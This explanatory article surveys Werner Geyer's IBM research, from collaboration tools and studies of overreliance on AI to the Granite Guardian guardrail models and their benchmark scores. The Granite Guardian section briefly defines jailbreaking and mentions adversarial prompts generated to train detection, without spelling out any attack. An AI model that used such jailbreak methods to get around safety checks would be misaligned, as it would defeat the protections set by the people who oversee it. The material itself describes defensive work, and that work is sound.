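# Werner Geyer's work on human-centered generative AI, guardrails and LLM-as-a-judge

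## Who is Werner Geyer, and what has he worked on?

Werner Geyer is a computer scientist at IBM Research who studies how people work with artificial intelligence. He first worked on software that helps office workers collaborate, then moved to AI in the late 2010s. As of November 2025, IBM Research listed him as Chief Scientist Human-Centered AI and Principal Research Scientist. His Bluesky profile gave the first title as "Chief Scientist Human-Center Trustworthy AI".

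Most of Geyer's recent work applies human-centered AI to generative AI, which produces new content such as text, code or images. Human-centered AI is research and design that start from the needs, abilities and control of the people who use AI or are affected by it. Geyer did nearly all of this work with colleagues, and much of it concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to an input called a prompt.

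A company that gives a generative AI model to its staff or customers faces several problems. People may accept a wrong answer because it reads well. Geyer has co-authored a study of how people form expectations of an AI partner in a cooperative game, as well as a set of design principles for generative AI. The model may also produce text that the company would never want to send. One defence is a guardrail model, a separate model that checks prompts or responses for defined risks, and Geyer co-authored the work on IBM's version, Granite Guardian. The company also has to check the quality of the outputs, often in volumes that no team could read. LLM-as-a-judge means using a language model to evaluate the output of a language model. Geyer helped to build EvalAssist, which *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes as a web application for refining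 the criteria that such a judge applies.

### Shared workspaces and company networks

According to the CV on the University of Mannheim's *Werner Geyer* page, Geyer did a bank traineeship, then a degree in computer science and business administration (1990 to 1995) and a doctorate in computer science (December 1995 to March 1999). By 2004 he was at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a group that was trying to fix a common annoyance in office work.

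*One Hundred Days in an Activity-Centric Collaboration Environment Based on Shared Objects* (Muller, Geyer and colleagues, 2004) describes ActivityExplorer, a prototype meant to spare people from guessing at the outset how big a piece of work would get. Chat and email are easy to start but hard to manage once a job involves more people or more weeks. Formal shared workspaces can handle large jobs but take too much effort for small ones, and moving everything from one tool to another later was difficult. ActivityExplorer was built from shared objects, each of which was a single message, chat, file, folder, to-do item or annotated screenshot with its own list of people who could open it. Users could attach any object to any other as a reply, so a thread grew only as the work required.

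In their example, a project lead, Bob, wants comments on a text for the company website. He drags the file onto the name of a colleague, Dan, and adds a message. When Dan opens the message hours later, its icon turns green on Bob's screen, so Bob starts a chat. The chat stays in the thread, so the two can resume it the next day. Bob then invites the web designer, Jane, into the chat, which gives her access only to the chat and not to the rest of the thread.

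Twenty researchers and thirteen interns used the prototype from April to July 2003 and created 1,487 objects in 203 threads. More than half of the threads never grew beyond one object, and 63% of those were chats, so much of the use was ordinary messaging. People used the longer threads much as the team had hoped, with 73 of the 90 mixing types of object. The interns also built large community threads, which nobody had planned. One of these, on tips and tricks, reached 74 objects. One intern told the team, "I never have used less email."

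The test conditions favored the program. The users all worked at IBM Research, the team had encouraged interns and their mentors to try it, and a team member interviewed seven of the thirteen interns. The server logs were not detailed enough to show whether people varied the membership from object to object, which was one of the main ideas.

The problem with the program's alerts matters most for Geyer's later work. The program sent an alert each time somebody opened an object. The designers had small groups in mind, and in the interns' big threads the alerts became constant. Some interns switched them off, and others asked to choose which events they would hear about. The same alerts were useful in small threads. For example, one intern's development team relied on them to coordinate changes to shared code near deadlines. The designers therefore kept the alerts and let users control which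 kinds they received and how many.

IBM turned the prototype into a product and introduced it in early 2005 at Lotusphere, its conference for users of its Lotus office software, according to ESJ's *Lotusphere 2005* (2005). In CRN's *Random Thoughts From The 'Phere (Lotusphere That Is)*, Geyer complained of "tool-centric" collaboration, in which closing a single sale leaves disconnected pieces in email, chat and document stores. Despite this complaint, the first release required users to watch an activity inbox as well as their email inbox. Geyer said that IBM planned to merge the two over time. Geyer, Muller and colleagues (2006) later gave their own account of how the research became a product in *Activity Explorer*, which lists Geyer first among its eight authors.

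Geyer's research then moved from teams to whole companies. He co-authored *Make new friends, but keep the old* (2009), which compared four algorithms for recommending people on a company's internal social network, using a survey of 500 users and a field study of 3,000. All four expanded users' friend lists. Algorithms based on existing social ties found more people whom users already knew, and users preferred those suggestions. Algorithms that compared what people had written were better at finding new friends. The best algorithm therefore depends on the purpose of the recommendations, and data scientists made a similar point about automated model-building ten years later.

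Geyer also worked on a project that let employees choose which of their colleagues' ideas to fund. In *Grassroots Innovation and Collaboration through Enterprise Crowdfunding*, Muller, Geyer and colleagues (2013) describe a trial in which 511 employees of a large multinational could allocate funds to proposals on an internal website. They report high participation, a lot of activity across departments, and motives that grew out of collective concerns. According to a guest post by the investor David Drake, IBM's first trial began in spring 2012, and Geyer was one of the five people who started the project. In *Crowdfunding in the Enterprise and on the Internet*, Vaish, Muller and colleagues, with Geyer as last author, compared workplace crowdfunding with crowdfunding on the open internet and found that workplace users emphasized collaboration and sociality.

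### The turn to AI

By 2019, Geyer was studying software as a possible colleague. He was fifth of nine authors on *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (Wang, Weisz and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with 20 data scientists at IBM about tools that might take over part of their job. These tools, called AutoAI in the paper, prepare a data set, work out useful features (the columns of data that a model uses), and then build and rank candidate models.

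Only five of the interviewees had tried such a tool, and the team showed all the interviewees a demonstration. Their reactions were mixed and often resigned. One said, "AutoAI is the future. I hate it, but it is the future." Another had run a tool on a problem he had already solved, and it produced a better model with no real data cleaning. His team rebuilt the original model as the tool recommended, and he had not touched it since. He wondered whether it felt like cheating, or whether he was afraid of putting himself out of a job.

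Other objections had little to do with jobs. Insurance claims data contain billing codes, and someone has to know which set of codes represents an emergency-room visit. Hospitals may prefer a model from the published literature even when a new one is better. One interviewee pointed out that data scientists often want to understand which factors are associated with an outcome, which a ranking by accuracy doesn't show. Some would trust the tool only after seeing how it had cleaned the data and built the model, while others needed only accurate results or a well-tested product. One asked for a way to keep chosen features in the model regardless of what the software selected, which is similar to what the interns had wanted from their alerts.

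Wang and colleagues concluded that designers should build AutoAI to augment data scientists rather than automate their work. They thought the tool should explain why it picked one model over another and leave the final choices, down to the code, to the data scientist. Their interviewees worked in a "scatter-gather" pattern: they met to agree on goals, worked alone, then met again to compare what they had learned. Wang and colleagues suggested that AutoAI could help such teams by tracking everyone's attempts and proposing analyses that nobody had tried yet.

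The interviews seem good evidence of what would make a data scientist accept such a tool, but they are much weaker evidence that the work will continue to need data scientists. The interviewees had their own jobs at stake, most had never used the software, and the study dates from 2019, before language models could write analysis code on request. One of the managers in the sample expected companies to need fewer data scientists. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) summarizes a later study by Wang and other co-authors, in which people in each role on data science teams thought their own tasks were too complex to automate and tended to believe that other people's tasks would be easier.

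Geyer and Casey Dugan then gave a talk on the choice between automation and collaboration at the 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Human-Centered AI @ IBM Research*, they acknowledge that automation affects the people who do the work today, such as drivers, authors and chemists. They say their own research looks at how people and AI can produce results together. The projects they list include data labeling, explanation and the automation of business processes. They turn last to generative models, which they say will change creative work and content production.

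The team's general aims are similar. IBM Research's *Human-Centered AI* page commits the group to systems that operate transparently, act equitably, respect privacy and serve people's needs, and it extends this to systems that run autonomously, because people still design them and live with the results. For general readers, Geyer, Justin Weisz, Claudio Santos Pinhanez and Elizabeth Daly wrote the team's explainer, *What is human-centered AI?*

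Geyer was one of thirteen members of the IBM AI Ethics Board working group that produced the 2023 position paper, whose first principle is that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it. IBM then describes the investment arm of a European bank, where analysts review transactions for signs of money laundering. Up to 95 to 99% of alerts in this line of work can be false alarms. An AI model removed 30% of the false alarms with no increase in risk and sorted the remaining alerts by category of risk. The analysts checked its assessments carefully at first, but after a few months they were following them blindly, although some of the alerts still pointed to real risks. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is usually called overreliance, and it happened here even though a human reviewer was formally in place throughout.

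A second case points the other way. At a European bank that was an IBM client, a model had cut false fraud alerts considerably, yet the clerks still felt overwhelmed and missed a lot of fraud. IBM concluded that the model should settle some alerts alone, since even at their best the clerks had very little chance of spotting the 0.1% that mattered. IBM counts this as augmentation too, and concedes that it sounds paradoxical. Such a principle ought to help most with decisions people would rather not make, but if handing a decision wholly to software can count as augmenting people, it gives a company little guidance on which decisions to keep. Both banks are anonymous, and the fraud case also advertises an IBM product, so neither case should be relied on much as measurement.

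### The HAI-GEN workshops

Since 2020 Geyer has also co-organized HAI-GEN, a yearly workshop on human-AI co-creation with generative models, held at the academic conference on intelligent user interfaces (IUI). It is for researchers and practitioners from AI and from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The lead has rotated, with IBM Research's list putting Geyer first in 2021 and 2024, Weisz first in 2022 and Mary Lou Maher first in 2023. Seven people, again including Geyer, organized the sixth edition (Mokryn, Shaer and colleagues, 2025, *HAI-GEN 2025*). Its speakers included Giulio Jacucci of the University of Helsinki, whose research covers modeling what people intend when they search, according to the HAI-GEN programme.

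Intent was not a central theme of the HAI-GEN workshops at first, but it had become one by 2024. In *HAI-GEN 2021* (2021), Geyer, Chilton and colleagues wrote about people already skilled in a creative field, who could use a generative model as a source of inspiration, a tool for manipulation or a creative partner. By the time of *HAI-GEN 2024* (2024), ChatGPT and Midjourney had reached the general public. In that paper, Geyer, Maher and colleagues took up the usability expert Jakob Nielsen's argument that users now need to specify only what they want, and no longer how to produce it. They accept that this "shifts control over from people to AI", but they also see new forms of co-creation in it. The description of the 2025 workshop repeats this formula and adds that enterprises are adopting the technology as rapidly as consumers.

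The skilled user of 2021 decides how to do the work and uses the model at chosen points. Someone who states only the desired result leaves the method to the model too, and must judge the output without having seen how it was produced. One of the data scientists in the 2019 interviews described almost exactly this arrangement, in which you upload the data, run a model and take the result, and said they would not trust it.

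## What do people need in order to work well with generative AI?

People who judge an AI system's output without seeing how it was produced rely on a mental model, a working idea of what the system knows, can do and will do next. They form these models quickly and mostly without noticing. In 2020, Geyer and eleven other researchers from IBM and Columbia University published a study of the mental models people form of an AI partner in a word game.

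### Beliefs about a partner in a word game

In the game Passcode, one player gives one-word hints about a secret word, and the other tries to guess it. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues used AI players for both roles but concentrated on the hint-giver, WordBot. WordBot was a neural network trained first on data about which words people associate with each other, then by trial and reward. It could also use a database of commonsense facts.

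This design was a poor guide to how WordBot played. The database records that Paris is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, yet WordBot's hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The team therefore also studied actual games. WordBot had no memory of earlier rounds, and it rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess. About 35% of its hints on places were bad, compared with 11% on food, and it had no knowledge of pop culture. It gave synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11%. Gero and colleagues conclude that an accurate description of an AI system has to cover its behavior over time, its knowledge of different subjects, and how it arrives at a single output.

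In the first of two studies, eleven people from IBM played alone or in pairs and thought aloud. The most common remarks, 18 out of 100, were about unexpected moves and often expressed distress or distrust. Some players kept finding reasons for clearly unhelpful hints, even when they looked back over the game. Others immediately blamed WordBot and were slow to admit that they might have misread it.

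In the second study, 89 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, guessed words from WordBot's hints. They played five or ten rounds and then answered questions about how they thought it worked. The team split them at the median number of wins. The less successful half believed more strongly, but wrongly, that WordBot adjusted its hints to their guesses (average rating 4.6, against 3.9 for the more successful half) and that it remembered past games (4.4 against 3.6). The less successful players also thought it gave more antonyms. The two halves did not differ significantly in what they thought WordBot knew about food, places or pop culture.

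The team only asked about beliefs after the games, so the study can't establish that accurate beliefs help people win. Losing may also shape beliefs, since someone who keeps losing may decide that the hints must be antonyms because nothing else would explain them. The results on experience seem more useful. Players who had ten rounds held much the same beliefs as players who had five, and familiarity with coding or machine learning did not predict who won. The study therefore doesn't support a company's expectation that staff will work out an AI tool through practice or that technical staff will manage better, although ten rounds is not much practice.

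Geyer later returned to the subject in a workplace setting. *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025) examines what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Michelle Brachman, Siya Kunde and colleagues conducted the study, and the dblp computer science bibliography lists Geyer as last author.

### Six principles for designers

If users don't reliably work out how a system behaves, its designers have to help them. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024), on which Geyer is the last of six authors, offers six principles for doing so, each with four strategies. The authors argue that most earlier guidelines were written with classification in mind, where designers worry about false positives and false negatives. Generative models raise a different problem because the same prompt can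 lead to a different output each time.

Weisz, Muller, He and Stephanie Houde wrote the first version, *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023), without Geyer. They based it on published research and a look at commercial products, and presented it at the HAI-GEN workshop. Comments from the workshop and from designers inside IBM led to a second version with eight principles.

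Eighteen practitioners, nearly all of them user experience designers, then tested the second version on nine commercial products, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. Each spent about an hour looking for examples of the principles in one product. They found 286, with at least one for every strategy they tested, but also a lot of overlap. One wrote, "Again?? I'm not copying my examples another time." Two principles, "design for exploration" and "design for optimization", overlapped the most. Weisz and colleagues decided that these were really user goals and dropped them from the list. They also renamed "design for human control", because evaluators kept applying it to editing tools that had nothing to do with AI.

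Finally, two IBM product teams tried the principles in 90-minute workshops. The four people working on an existing tool for testing prompts came up with 46 design ideas, and the ten people planning a new chatbot came up with 56.

Suppose an internet provider wants an assistant that drafts replies to customers, which support staff then check and send. Weisz and colleagues' first principle is "design responsibly." To follow it, the designers would watch the staff at work to find out whether writing replies is what slows them down. They would look for conflicts of interest, such as one between a manager who bought the tool for speed and the staff who hear the complaints when a reply is wrong. They would also decide whether the assistant should answer questions outside its job, such as a request for legal advice, and set up a way to report harmful drafts.

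"Design for mental models" addresses the trouble players had with WordBot. Staff should learn that the same question may produce a different draft tomorrow, and designers should ask them how they think the assistant works. Weisz and colleagues suggest asking users of a question-answering system how it knew who the current president is. Users who say it looked the answer up on the web may need to hear about hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a model produces without any basis. A support worker could just as easily assume that the assistant has checked the customer's account. The assistant should also adapt to its users, such as by asking what tone they prefer.

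Under "design for appropriate trust and reliance", the provider would tell staff what the assistant does badly, show them the policy document behind each draft, and make clear that the assistant only makes suggestions. It would also add friction where a mistake would be serious, perhaps by having staff write their own answer before they see the draft.

The other three principles deal with features specific to generative AI. "Design for generative variability" could mean offering several drafts, keeping a history of them and marking where they differ, since one draft might promise a refund in five days and another in ten. "Design for co-creation" would help staff word their requests, give them controls for length and tone, and let them edit drafts with the assistant. "Design for imperfection" would have the assistant flag doubtful passages, check each draft against the source documents, and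 offer easy ways to correct the draft or send feedback.

Geyer's colleagues had tried such flags before. Weisz and colleagues describe a 2021 prototype for translating program code that highlighted parts of a translation according to the model's confidence in them. In a 2022 study, software engineers used code translations partly to improve their own knowledge of programming. Geyer did not co-author either the 2021 or the 2022 study.

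The tests of the principles show only that designers, all from IBM, understood them, recognized them in existing products and had plenty of ideas when they used them. Nobody measured whether people make fewer mistakes with the resulting products. Finding a strategy in ChatGPT is not evidence that the strategy works. In a final survey, clarity ratings rose from 4.29 to 4.58 out of 5, but the respondents had all seen an earlier version and might have found almost any wording clearer the second time.

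Evidence about users has to come from experiments on particular strategies. Geyer co-authored tests of friction and of flagging doubtful text, two strategies the support assistant would rely on.

### Making people think first

Psychologists and designers call this kind of friction a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts routine thinking at the moment of decision. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found earlier that such steps reduced overreliance when people made decisions with AI advice, although people rated the most effective ones lowest. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these steps also reduce overreliance when people write with AI.

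Their task was similar to the support assistant's. A human resources department needed good example conversations to train a model to answer employees' questions. Thirty-four employees each wrote replies to eight questions on subjects such as maternity leave and hotel bookings. For each question, they had a reference document and a reply suggested by a language model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Four of the suggestions were accurate, and the other four were hallucinations that fitted the question but had no support in the document. The instructions warned participants that the AI might be wrong and told them to check.

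Each participant had one of three forcing functions switched on for half of the tasks. "Formulate" made people write their own reply before seeing the suggestion. "Read First" made them look at the document before the full task appeared. "Highlight" colored the sentences in the document most similar to the suggestion. Four authors then scored the replies on six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness, without knowing which condition each reply came from.

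Average quality was 5.77 when the suggestion was accurate and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. Participants used the accurate suggestions in about 92% of cases and the hallucinated ones in about 13%. The forcing functions did not significantly change either result. Ashktorab and colleagues say in their introduction that the functions improved quality overall, but they report p = .079 for that effect, above the usual .05 threshold.

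This is weaker evidence against forcing functions than it may seem. Participants already rejected almost nine in ten of the hallucinations, so there was little overreliance left to prevent, and 34 people divided among three functions is a small sample for detecting a modest benefit. It is also unclear how much of the drop in quality the hallucinations caused, because they always came with the same four questions, which may just have been harder. For example, the correct reply to the question about maternity leave was that the agent did not know and that the employee should ask a manager.

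One result suggests that forcing functions could backfire. When they were switched off, people in the Formulate group used the AI's text in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people who found it tiring to write their own replies relied on the AI as soon as they could. They recommend using forcing functions only when the model is not confident. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = .09), so this result is only a reason for caution.

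The individual replies are more worrying. One person in the Formulate group first wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the hallucinated suggestion, they told the employee to sign up for benefits with the new employer, because benefits might otherwise be reduced or eliminated. This person had thought first, as the remedy requires, and then replaced a harmless answer with a wrong one. They reworded the suggestion without pressing the copy button, so a log of copying would not have recorded it. Other participants pasted in a wrong suggestion and added the correct answer after it. One such reply told the employee that they could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel stay, and then to book with a personal card. In writing, people can accept and reject AI advice in the same paragraph, whereas research on such advice usually assumes that they do one or the other.

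Ashktorab and colleagues also sorted participants by how they relied on the AI, and reported that people who underused it wrote nearly as well as those who relied on it appropriately. But the groups cannot be right as described. The paper classes 19 of the 34 participants as never using an accurate suggestion, which is impossible if participants used 92% of the accurate suggestions.

### Hiding or highlighting doubtful text

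A designer can change the answer the reader sees instead of slowing the reader down. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 employees of their company in 22 countries. Participants imagined they were journalists and read four short biographies, written by ChatGPT, of people they had mostly never heard of. On average, 43% of the factual claims in the original biographies were wrong.

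Each participant saw one of five versions. The first was plain text. The second marked the doubtful parts in orange, and the third marked the reliable parts in blue. The fourth replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", and the fifth made them vaguer, for example by changing "to Paris in 1950" to "to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open a Wikipedia page to check.

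| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Correct judgments | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the system significantly more when the doubtful parts were missing or vague than in any other version. However, their judgments were significantly better only when compared with the version that highlighted doubtful text. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding such text also calibrates trust better than the plain answer does. The difference was in that direction but was not significant. They found no significant differences in how often people opened the Wikipedia page or how much they wanted to use the system.

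The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the highlights were accurate. A reader who disbelieved everything in orange should have done very well, but readers who saw the highlights got about a third of their judgments wrong. They also opened the Wikipedia page least often, though that difference could be due to chance. They may have taken the highlights as a substitute for checking.

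The highlights were accurate because human annotators had labeled the facts, and the researchers also corrected the vague versions by hand. The experiment therefore tests what happens when somebody already knows which claims are false. The extra trust is deserved then, because the false claims are gone. An automatic detector would leave in some false claims and remove some true ones, and readers would have no way to tell. Do and Geyer acknowledge this problem and say their findings do not apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human checking. As a compromise, they suggest letting readers hover over the hidden text to see it.

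Hiding doubtful text would also make the support assistant's drafts less useful. A draft that promises a refund "in due course" may be less wrong than one with a false date, but the customer asked for a date. An employee who sees the doubtful date in orange can at least look it up.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), which Geyer also co-authored, reports more favorable results for highlighting. In two experiments, the 208 participants preferred and trusted answers in which color showed how factual each phrase was likely to be, and found them easier to check than plain text. These are only ratings, though, and people can find an answer easy to check and still judge it wrongly. On the evidence so far, a company should not rely on highlights alone to catch errors.

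### What people do with it at work

The researchers chose the task in these experiments. To find out what people choose to do themselves, Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues, with Geyer as last author, surveyed employees of a large international technology company for *Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work* (2025). They surveyed 216 people in summer 2023 and 107 in fall 2024.

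The share of participants who had used an LLM for work rose from 24.5% to 34.6%, and the share who had never used one fell from 20.8% to 8.4%. Use may also have spread beyond technical staff. Participants who used LLMs for work rated their programming experience at an average of 6.1 out of 10 in 2023 and 4.3 in 2024, while the average for all participants barely changed.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Both surveys recruited volunteers through the company's internal chat channels and did not follow the same people from one year to the next. In 2023, 119 people gave up during the detailed questions about their LLM use, which could have skewed the results in either direction. The company also restricted some LLM tools at the time because of privacy concerns, so low use did not necessarily mean low interest.

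At work, people mostly used LLMs to create text, code or ideas, to find or learn information, and to improve something they had already written. They wanted future tools to work with their own data, fit into their existing workflows, automate tasks, and provide new insights, guidance and validation. An assistant with access to a company's data could ground its answers in the right documents, but users would also need to understand more about what it had and hadn't looked at.

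Geyer led a case study of using generative AI for something close to the validation that these workers wanted. The 2025 paper, on which dblp lists him as the first of nine authors, looks at how generative AI can help evaluate epics, the large items of work that software teams plan and then break down into smaller tasks. The AI gives feedback on an epic's quality, whereas in the human resources experiment it supplied a draft and people had to find the mistakes.

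## How does Granite Guardian flag risky text, and what is left to the company using it?

In Do and Geyer's experiment on hiding doubtful text, people had already identified the false claims. A company that checks thousands of answers a day needs software to do this. Granite Guardian, IBM's family of guardrail models, can check whether a set of documents supports an answer and whether a prompt or response is harmful.

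*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version, 3.0. Geyer is the twentieth of the report's 23 authors. He is not among the five marked as equal contributors or the four corresponding authors. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Prasanna Sattigeri led the project. The report doesn't describe what each author did, so Geyer's contribution is unclear.

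### What the models look for

Granite Guardian 3.0 covers ten risks. The broadest is harm, meaning anything widely considered harmful. Five narrower risks are social bias, profanity, sexual content, violence, and unethical behavior such as fraud or theft. The models can check prompts and responses for these six. They check only prompts for jailbreaking, which is an attempt to manipulate a model into ignoring its safety rules.

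The other three risks arise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. The search may fetch documents that don't help (context relevance), the response may make claims that the documents don't support (groundedness), or the response may not address what the user asked (answer relevance). In one example, the document gives December 24, 1922 as Jonas Mekas's date of birth and July 16, 1964 as the date he first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. A response that gives his birth date as the date of the screening fails the groundedness check, even though that date appears in the document.

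IBM chose the risks based partly on its AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that also guides its wider approach to AI safety and governance. IBM says *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* covers "many key dimensions" in the Atlas, which is not all of them, so a company that installs the model still has to deal with the remaining risks in other ways.

### How a model learns to answer yes or no

Granite Guardian receives each text inside a fixed template. The template begins with instructions to act as a safety agent and to judge either the user's message or the assistant's. The text and a written definition of one risk follow, each between its own markers. The template ends with the question of whether the message is harmful according to that definition, which the model must answer "Yes" or "No". "Yes" always means the risk is present, so a "Yes" on groundedness means the response is not grounded.

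Padhi and colleagues made the Granite Guardian models by fine-tuning two Granite 3.0 language models, which means training them further on examples of one task. The two models have 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Versions that could already follow instructions worked better than raw ones, and the team suspects this is because earlier safety training had taught those versions to tell desirable text from undesirable text.

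People labeled some of the training examples. Three annotators independently labeled each pair of prompt and response, starting with 7,000 pairs. The team then used an early version of the model to find the 1,000 pairs it was least certain about, and had people label those too. This is a sensible use of a limited labeling budget, because the model learns little from labels on easy cases. Annotators agreed least about jailbreaking, so the model had less consistent examples of it. The 18 annotators varied in age, ethnicity and education, but all lived in the United States. A company elsewhere may find that its staff and customers judge profanity or bias differently.

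Language models wrote the rest of the examples. Some were harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis, which should make Granite Guardian less likely to flag a prompt because of a single word. Others were plausible but wrong answers to questions about a document. The team also generated adversarial prompts to teach Granite Guardian to recognize attempts to get around safeguards.

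### From an answer to a score

A yes or no is often too crude, so Granite Guardian also gives a probability of risk. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and they assign a probability to every token that could come next. Granite Guardian takes the 20 most likely first tokens of its answer. It adds up the probabilities of all the variants of "yes", such as "Yes" and "YES", and does the same for "no". The score is then:

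probability of risk = "yes" total ÷ ("yes" total + "no" total)

In an invented example, the variants of "yes" have a total probability of 0.60 and those of "no" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. The score is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67. A company would flag this text with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7. The score measures the model's confidence, and a company would have to check on its own data whether two in three texts with this score are actually harmful.

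### How well it worked in 2024

Padhi and colleagues compared the models with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on a combined set of public tests for harmful text. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. F1 combines the two into one number, which is low if either is low. All three depend on the threshold, unlike AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

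| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.781 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.674 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.852 | 0.627 | 0.723 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.607 | 0.710 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.849 | 0.295 | 0.438 |

The 8B model had the best AUC and F1, but the comparison with ShieldGemma was unfair. ShieldGemma checks text against one policy at a time, and the team gave it only the policy on dangerous content, while the tests also included other kinds of harm. This may largely explain its low recall.

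Granite Guardian's lead over Llama Guard also shrinks when false alarms have to be kept low. With the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged) held at 10%, Granite Guardian's 8B model caught 68% of harmful texts and Llama Guard 2 caught 66%. At 1%, Granite Guardian's model caught 29% and Llama Guard 3 8B caught 32%.

Because most real prompts are harmless, a false positive rate of 10% can produce many false alarms. If a company received 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and the 8B model did as well on them as it did in the tests, the results would be roughly as follows.

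| False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 990 | 6% |
| 1% | 29 | 99 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 42% |

At the loosest setting, staff would read about 15 false alarms for every harmful prompt they found, and 32 harmful prompts would still get through. Precision was much higher in the tests, at 0.781, because about 40% of the test texts were harmful. I expect few companies would see a share near that in ordinary use.

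The 8B model had an average AUC of 0.854 on groundedness across nine data sets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. It came second to MiniCheck, a model of similar size trained only for this task, which scored 0.873. WeCheck, another specialist model with about a twentieth of the parameters, scored 0.850. A company that only wanted to check answers against documents therefore had little reason in 2024 to prefer the 8B model, though it could also check for other risks.

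The report has much less on those other risks, concentrating on general harm and groundedness because standard tests for the rest were still developing. With the jailbreaking definition, the model caught every jailbreak prompt in one data set, but a model that flags everything would too, and the report gives no false positive rate for that result.

### Later versions and outside tests

Version 3.1, released on December 17, 2024, according to Featherless' *granite guardian 3.1 8b* (2024), added a check for AI agents. Agents act by sending function calls, which are requests to other software. In an example from IBM's documentation, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The agent's call contains the right video number but puts it under a name that the tool doesn't recognize, and Granite Guardian flags the error. The check compares the call with the user's request and the available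 tools, but it doesn't assess whether the company would want the agent to do what the user asked.

LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research* dates version 3.2 to February 2025 and version 3.3 to August 2025. For version 3.2, IBM cut the 8B model to 5 billion parameters, which made it 1.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy, according to IBM Research. Version 3.2 could also flag harmful comments in longer conversations. Version 3.3 can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In the Warhol example, it identified the wrong date and noted that the date was Mekas's birthday, which would help someone correct the response.

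The current version of Granite Guardian in late 2026 appears to be 4.1, released in April 2026. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* describes it as a direct replacement for 3.3 with more risk definitions. IBM has since released newer language models, but IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* includes no guardrail model.

In scores published by Ollama (2026), which distributes the model, the upgrade to 4.1 raised accuracy on function calls from 0.74 to 0.79 but lowered F1 on safety tests from 0.81 to 0.79. The largest gain was in judging whether a response meets several written requirements at once, where accuracy rose from 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.844. That should help companies that write their own criteria, but a company that mainly wants to catch harmful text should test 4.1 before switching.

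Geyer also co-wrote the conference paper *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), which has 22 authors. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* lists only IBM Research as the developer of version 4.1 and refers readers to that paper, so there is no public basis for crediting Geyer with the later models.

The best independent result for the Granite Guardian models comes from GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 data sets assembled by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. IBM Research reported in 2025 that its top four models scored 85% or 86%, and that the best model from another company scored 82%. The tests included French, German, Italian and Spanish, although IBM had trained the models only on English.

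*Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a much smaller competing safety classifier, compares it with Granite Guardian 3.3. IBM's model did better on plain harmful requests, but on one set of attacks against a protected language model it scored 0.111, compared with 0.905 for an earlier version of Semalith. Granite Guardian also flagged 55% of 532 texts labeled safe. The Semalith paper treats this as a serious concern for financial companies, but the texts come from BeaverTails, a data set of answers to deliberately provocative questions, and Semalith itself flagged 47% of them. Ordinary customer messages should cause fewer false alarms, though these figures can't show how many fewer.

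### What the company has to decide

Even with a better model, the company has to define what it wants to flag. The definition is part of the template, so a company can write its own without retraining the model. IBM's documentation gives an example in which a custom definition covers personal information in a prompt, and the model flags a message containing a social security number.

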